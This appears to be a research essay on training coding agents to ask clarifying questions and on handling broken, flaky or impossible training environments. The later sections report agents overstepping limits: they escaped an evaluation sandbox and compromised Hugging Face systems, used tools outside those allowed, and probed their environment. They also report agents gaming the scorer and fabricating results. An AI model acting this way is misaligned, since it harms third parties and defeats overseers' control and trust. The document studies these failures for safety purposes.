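| Source of the questions | Issues fixed (per cent) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| No questions, complete issue | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI did this with 41 per cent fewer questions. The complete issue contained the answers to only about 37 per cent of each model's questions. So even after training, a user would have been unable to answer many of the questions or would already have answered them in the issue.

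### How far the training carries over

CLARITI trained on issues from different software projects than those in its test. Trinh and colleagues found that training on database tasks improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though training on the same domain helped more. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing uncertainty it could not resolve. That is plausible, but both domains used the same simulated person and the same rules for creating gaps in the tasks, so the model may have partly learned how this test works.

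Sun and colleagues tried their agent on full repairs, a task it had not trained on. On 100 vague issues, its success rate rose from 29 to about 36 per cent, and it asked 1.8 questions per issue instead of 0.1. On complete issues, its success rate fell from 55.8 to about 53 per cent. Both changes in success rate are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

They also had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the others, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79 per cent of its sessions. Participants rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it resolved barely more problems than the untrained model (71 per cent compared with 70), and some participants complained of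 excessive or generic questions.

All three training studies started with clear issues and made them vague, so the simulated user always had a complete description. Issues that a clarity filter drops have no such description, but the rewriting methods could supply one. A developer could give the agent the original vague issue and give the simulated user the rewritten version, which adds details from the solution and tests. For the `copy` issue, the agent could then ask whether to repair the setting or retire it, and learn that the expected fix is a warning. The developer could also use the clear version to train coding and the vague one to train asking.

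An agent can learn to ask questions without learning to report that a task cannot be done. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study also criticized the trained agent for looping when the details it asked for were unavailable. PPP penalizes questions that the user cannot answer, but it does not reward the agent for concluding that the work has to stop.

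## Broken and flaky environments: repair and drop them, or teach agents to report them?

An agent can ask the user to clarify a vague request, but the user can't help when the container lacks a package that SymPy needs, or when the test for `kernS` fails on every third run regardless of the code. Developers usually repair or drop such environments. A few instead train agents on faults, and OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks.

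### Which faults can an agent see?

An agent can only report a fault that it can observe, and in most of the training described so far it never sees the tests. That rules out a large share of the common faults:

| Fault | Can the agent notice it? |
|---|---|
| A file, link or login that the task needs is missing | Yes, when it tries to use it |
| The container has no access to a website that the task needs | Yes |
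| The container lacks a tool or has too little memory | Yes, usually from an error message |
| The hidden tests need a setup file that nobody copied into the container | No |
| The hidden tests import a module that newer versions of a library no longer contain | No |
| A hidden test passes on some runs and fails on others (a flaky test) | No |
| The verifier runs out of time | No |

There are few figures on how common each fault is. The maintainers of an open collection of Python tasks built from error reports examined 200 attempts in which the infrastructure had worked, and only 10 had succeeded. They sorted the 190 failures by hand and attributed 30 per cent to missing fixtures (setup code that a test refers to by name) and 24 per cent to outdated modules. Both faults are in the test files, so an agent without access to the tests could not have reported the cause of more than half of these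 failures.

The maintainers then wrote rules that scan the task files for such faults, which cut the collection from 759 tasks to 261. On the same 200 attempts, the rules would have removed 140 failures and no successes, leaving 50 failures and 10 successes. This test favors the rules, because the maintainers wrote them after studying those attempts. Some of the discarded tasks were probably worth repairing. The original projects defined the missing fixtures in a file that never reached the container, so copying one more file per task might have fixed many of them.

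### What five runs can show

Reflection AI's validation check for Beam's command-line tasks had to give the right result five times out of five. A single run would catch a container that never works. The repetition is there for faults that come and go, and it catches fewer of them than one might expect:

| How often the test wrongly fails a correct solution | Chance of passing three runs out of three (per cent) | Chance of passing five out of five (per cent) |
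|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 86 | 77 |
| 1 run in 10 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 run in 5 | 51 | 33 |
| 1 run in 2 | 13 | 3 |

Running each test five times catches nearly all tests that fail about half the time, but misses most tests that fail one run in ten. A developer would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching a test that fails one run in 20.

The conditions of the runs matter as well as their number. For software tasks that ask an agent to restore a deleted feature, Reflection AI used three trials instead of five, but ran them under the resource limits used in training and dropped any task with inconsistent results. Some faults, such as containers with too few resources and verifiers that ran out of time, appeared only when the company put a first batch of invented command-line tasks through the whole process, from automatic checks to training. It used these faults to improve the pipeline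 that generates the tasks, so the repairs apply to future tasks as well as present ones.

A successful rollout can still come from a faulty environment, because a capable agent may work around a missing tool. Reflection AI therefore had a judge model check successful rollouts for environment problems that might have interfered with the intended solution.

### What a faulty environment teaches

Broken environments are worth dropping because they waste computation and make rewards noisy. How much harm the noise does depends on whether it is related to the agent's behaviour.

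Suppose a model has mastered `kernS` and repairs it in all eight rollouts, but the test wrongly fails one run in ten. The verifier then has a 57 per cent chance of rejecting at least one correct repair. If it rejects exactly one, that repair gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. With a reliable test, all eight would get zero advantage, and a filter could drop the task as mastered. With the flaky test, the measured pass rate is about 90 per cent, so a filter that drops only tasks at 100 per cent will usually keep it. The false failures are random, so over many groups they don't push the model in any particular direction and mostly make the updates noisier.

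A tight time limit is worse, because it fails slow solutions more often than fast ones. Training then favours fast code even if nobody asked for speed.

The most harmful faults are probably those an agent can get around by doing something it shouldn't. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its "updated" time to exactly noon on a given date. The interface had no function for setting the time, so the agent went outside the tools it was meant to use to change it, and received a positive reward. A pass-rate filter would keep this task once a rollout had succeeded this way. Running a reference solution would expose the fault only if the solution had to use the same interface as the agent.

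According to OpenAI, its models increasingly learned to probe their surroundings during training, particularly when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that drove most of the incident. This is the most direct evidence from a developer that models pick up bad habits from training in faulty environments. But OpenAI reports no comparison run on repaired tasks, so it is unclear how much of the increase the faults caused. The company also found the pattern by later reviewing the model's reasoning, when it already knew what to look for.

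### Training on faults made on purpose

Dropping every faulty environment leaves an agent unprepared for the faults it will meet in use. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, replayed agents on nine public benchmarks with realistic tools and recorded 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 (about one in seven) were errors. The agents may have caused some of these themselves, for instance by writing a bad request, but an agent has to deal with those errors too.

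How an agent should respond to a fault depends on whether the fault will go away. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test of 30 multi-step tasks with nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. Other faults, including refused permissions, missing resources and login requirements, last for the whole run, so the agent has to switch tools, find other data or report that it cannot get what it needs.

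An agent can tell temporary faults from permanent ones with far less effort than a developer needs to tell an infeasible task from one that is too hard. If half of all faults are temporary, and each retry of a temporary fault works half the time, three failed retries leave only a one-in-nine chance that the fault is temporary. Training can teach agents the sensible habit of retrying a few times and then looking for another route. It is harder to teach them what to do when there is no other route.

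Dong and colleagues train agents only to recover from tool errors. They built 557 simulated services, sorted the recorded errors into eight families and inserted them at random into the tools' responses. Nine models then attempted the tasks, and another model compared successes with failures on the same task to extract rules for recovery. To make training examples, the system restores a failed rollout to just before its first mistake, shows the model the relevant rule and lets it continue. It keeps the continuation only if the verifier confirms that the agent completed the task, and removes the rule from the stored text. The last stage trains the model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of fault-free and faulty rollouts. Dong and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed strong alternatives on tool-use benchmarks, including one with noisy tools.

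The simulated services included tasks with inserted faults only if recovery was possible and a program could verify it. This makes sense for teaching recovery, but it means a correct report of a permanent fault can never become a training example. An agent trained this way may get better at overcoming obstacles without getting better at recognizing the ones it can't overcome.

The mixed groups would cause another problem if they were used with permanent faults. Suppose six of eight rollouts have working tools and succeed, while the other two meet a fault that makes the task infeasible. One of these two honestly reports the fault and the other invents a result. If only success earns a reward, both get an advantage of −1.73. If all eight had met the fault and failed, both would have had an advantage of zero. The equal penalty does not favour inventing over reporting, but it adds noise, and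 nothing in the group makes honest reports more likely.

The test in *Bench2Robust* (2026) could supply what this training lacks. All three of its scenarios can include random faults. In one, the system also blocks one of two interchangeable tools for the whole run, but the agent can still succeed by switching to the other. In another, the system blocks every route to a solution. A developer could train an agent on both versions of the same task, rewarding it for solving the task when a second tool is available and for reporting infeasibility when every route is blocked. The agent would then lose reward if it gave up at the first blocked tool in the solvable version or never gave up in the unsolvable one.

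Training like this needs a sound task to start from. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserts a fault at a chosen step to see whether agents detect it and recover. It first reduced 400 candidate tasks to 312 by requiring, among other things, that the environment run locally and that a correct sequence of tool calls be available, and then drew 24 tasks from the 312. Without this screening, the inserted fault would have been indistinguishable from one that was already there. Developers can therefore both drop faulty environments and train on faults, and training on faults gives them an extra reason to validate the original tasks.

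Repairs could also provide natural examples of infeasible tasks. When a developer finds that a task lacks a data file and adds it, the old and repaired versions form a pair that differs only in a real fault, and the reference solution fails only on the old version. Using such pairs avoids the worry that invented obstacles are easier to recognize than natural ones, but it works only for faults that the agent can see and cannot fix itself. If the container lacks a package but has access to a download site, for example, the agent should install the package.

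Agents could also help developers find these faults. On 12 May 2026, during an OpenAI training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. The note contained most of what a good infeasibility report needs, but the agent addressed it to other agents, who should not have supplied the file. With a command for reporting broken tasks, the agent could have sent the same information to people able to fix the problem.

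Such a command could be useful even without a reward. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are broken, and at least one rollout reports the fault in 10 of them. If agents also wrongly report 10 of the 980 sound tasks, the developer has 20 tasks to inspect instead of 1,000, and half of them are broken. A program can often check a specific complaint, such as a missing file. No developer seems to have published results from using this kind of reporting channel in training.

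### Impossible tasks in the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's evaluations show what persistent agents may do with broken tasks. In July 2026, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, when agents left their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that the chance of an agent taking part in the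 misconduct could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did.

This fits what METR found when it investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the flaw specified in the task. METR calls such tasks effectively broken, but adds that it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw permits a break-in.

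These findings link impossible tasks to the misconduct but do not show that an impossible task usually leads to it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread even 20,000 of them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no model had solved. Only about 1,200 agents in all used the main message board, so on that assumption most agents with unsolved tasks did not use it, whether because they behaved better, never discovered it or ran out of time. METR also depended on rollouts that OpenAI supplied, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for use of the board. METR lists its heavy reliance on AI agents to read the rollouts as a limitation.

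### Would removing the tasks have been enough?

If OpenAI had dropped the 198 unsolved tasks beforehand, it would have removed nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is the best argument from the incident for filtering. That argument is weaker for an evaluation than for training, because OpenAI was trying to measure the most that its models could do, and a task that no earlier model has solved may be impossible or may reveal a dangerous new ability.

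The filter might also have missed many impossible tasks. If the creators' estimate applies to all 898, about 270 to 360 of them cannot be solved in the intended way, at least 70 more than the 198 that no model answered. The estimate may be too high, but models may also have answered some impossible tasks in some other way, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its answer. A pass-rate filter would have kept those tasks.

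Filtering the evaluation also would not have changed the agents' habits, which training had helped to form. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to create an impossible task. The agent worked on it at length and tried to get outside the limits of its environment. Submitting the finished spreadsheet to the verifier would not have caught this fault, because the spreadsheet can be correct even if the agent cannot open the links. A check would have had to open the links from inside the agent's container.

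OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training examples, but that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Even accurate filters would leave some broken tasks in a large pool. If 5 per cent of a million tasks were broken and the filters caught 99 per cent of those, 500 would remain. At eight rollouts per task, each pass through the data would give the model 4,000 chances to learn from a broken environment.

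### Would agents that could stop have been enough?

The agents' main failing seems to have been what they did after recognizing that a task was impossible. METR found that many of them were already very confident of this when they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer. GPT-5.5 showed a milder version of the same problem in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it noticed far more obstacles than it properly reported. The evaluation's instructions did not encourage agents to report impossible tasks. They told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, which left an agent with an impossible task no legitimate way to succeed.

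Better instructions might have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This result measures misconduct, not whether agents reported problems, so some agents may have kept working harmlessly until they ran out of time. The drop does show that the misconduct depended heavily on the setting and not only on what the models had learned.

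Agents may once have stopped more often. In a separate article on models that work for long periods, OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of their environment, whereas a newer one often kept trying. The company gives no rates and does not say which part of the training caused the change. Filtered training data could be one cause, but so could longer time limits or rewarding only success. OpenAI also regards persistence as crucial for complex tasks, so it would not want to train it away altogether.

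Agents would have had to be very reliable at stopping. If 99 per cent of 4,400 agents with unsolved tasks had stopped, 44 would still have carried on, and METR traces the main message board to a single agent that was asking for help with an impossible task. At this scale, it works best to both remove impossible tasks and teach agents to stop, because the effects multiply. Cutting both the number of impossible tasks and the share of agents that persist with them to a tenth would leave one hundredth as many agents persisting.

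Limiting how long the agents could reason would also have helped. OpenAI let some agents reason far longer than its products allow, and those that reasoned longest were the most likely to end up on the board. But a limit would have made the test a less complete measure of what the models could do.

### OpenAI's plan to reward safe stopping

OpenAI has since adopted a version of the argument for teaching agents to stop. Its August 2026 plan says agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible. The company is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished the task. They reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping when necessary. The technical report adds that OpenAI will train models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and possible failures.

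This change is notable from a developer of OpenAI's size, because most published work on rewarding such reports uses small models and single questions. OpenAI is also in effect admitting that it is not enough to reward only success on training tasks that developers believe are solvable. It says it is already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but as of early October 2026 it does not seem to have published any results from these graders. Useful results would include how often the trained agents stop on sound tasks.

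OpenAI has not explained how a grader will determine that a task is broken. For the spreadsheet, a program could confirm that the agent had no way to open the links. For many ExploitGym tasks, nobody may know whether a break-in is possible, so a grader could confirm only that the agent had found no way in.
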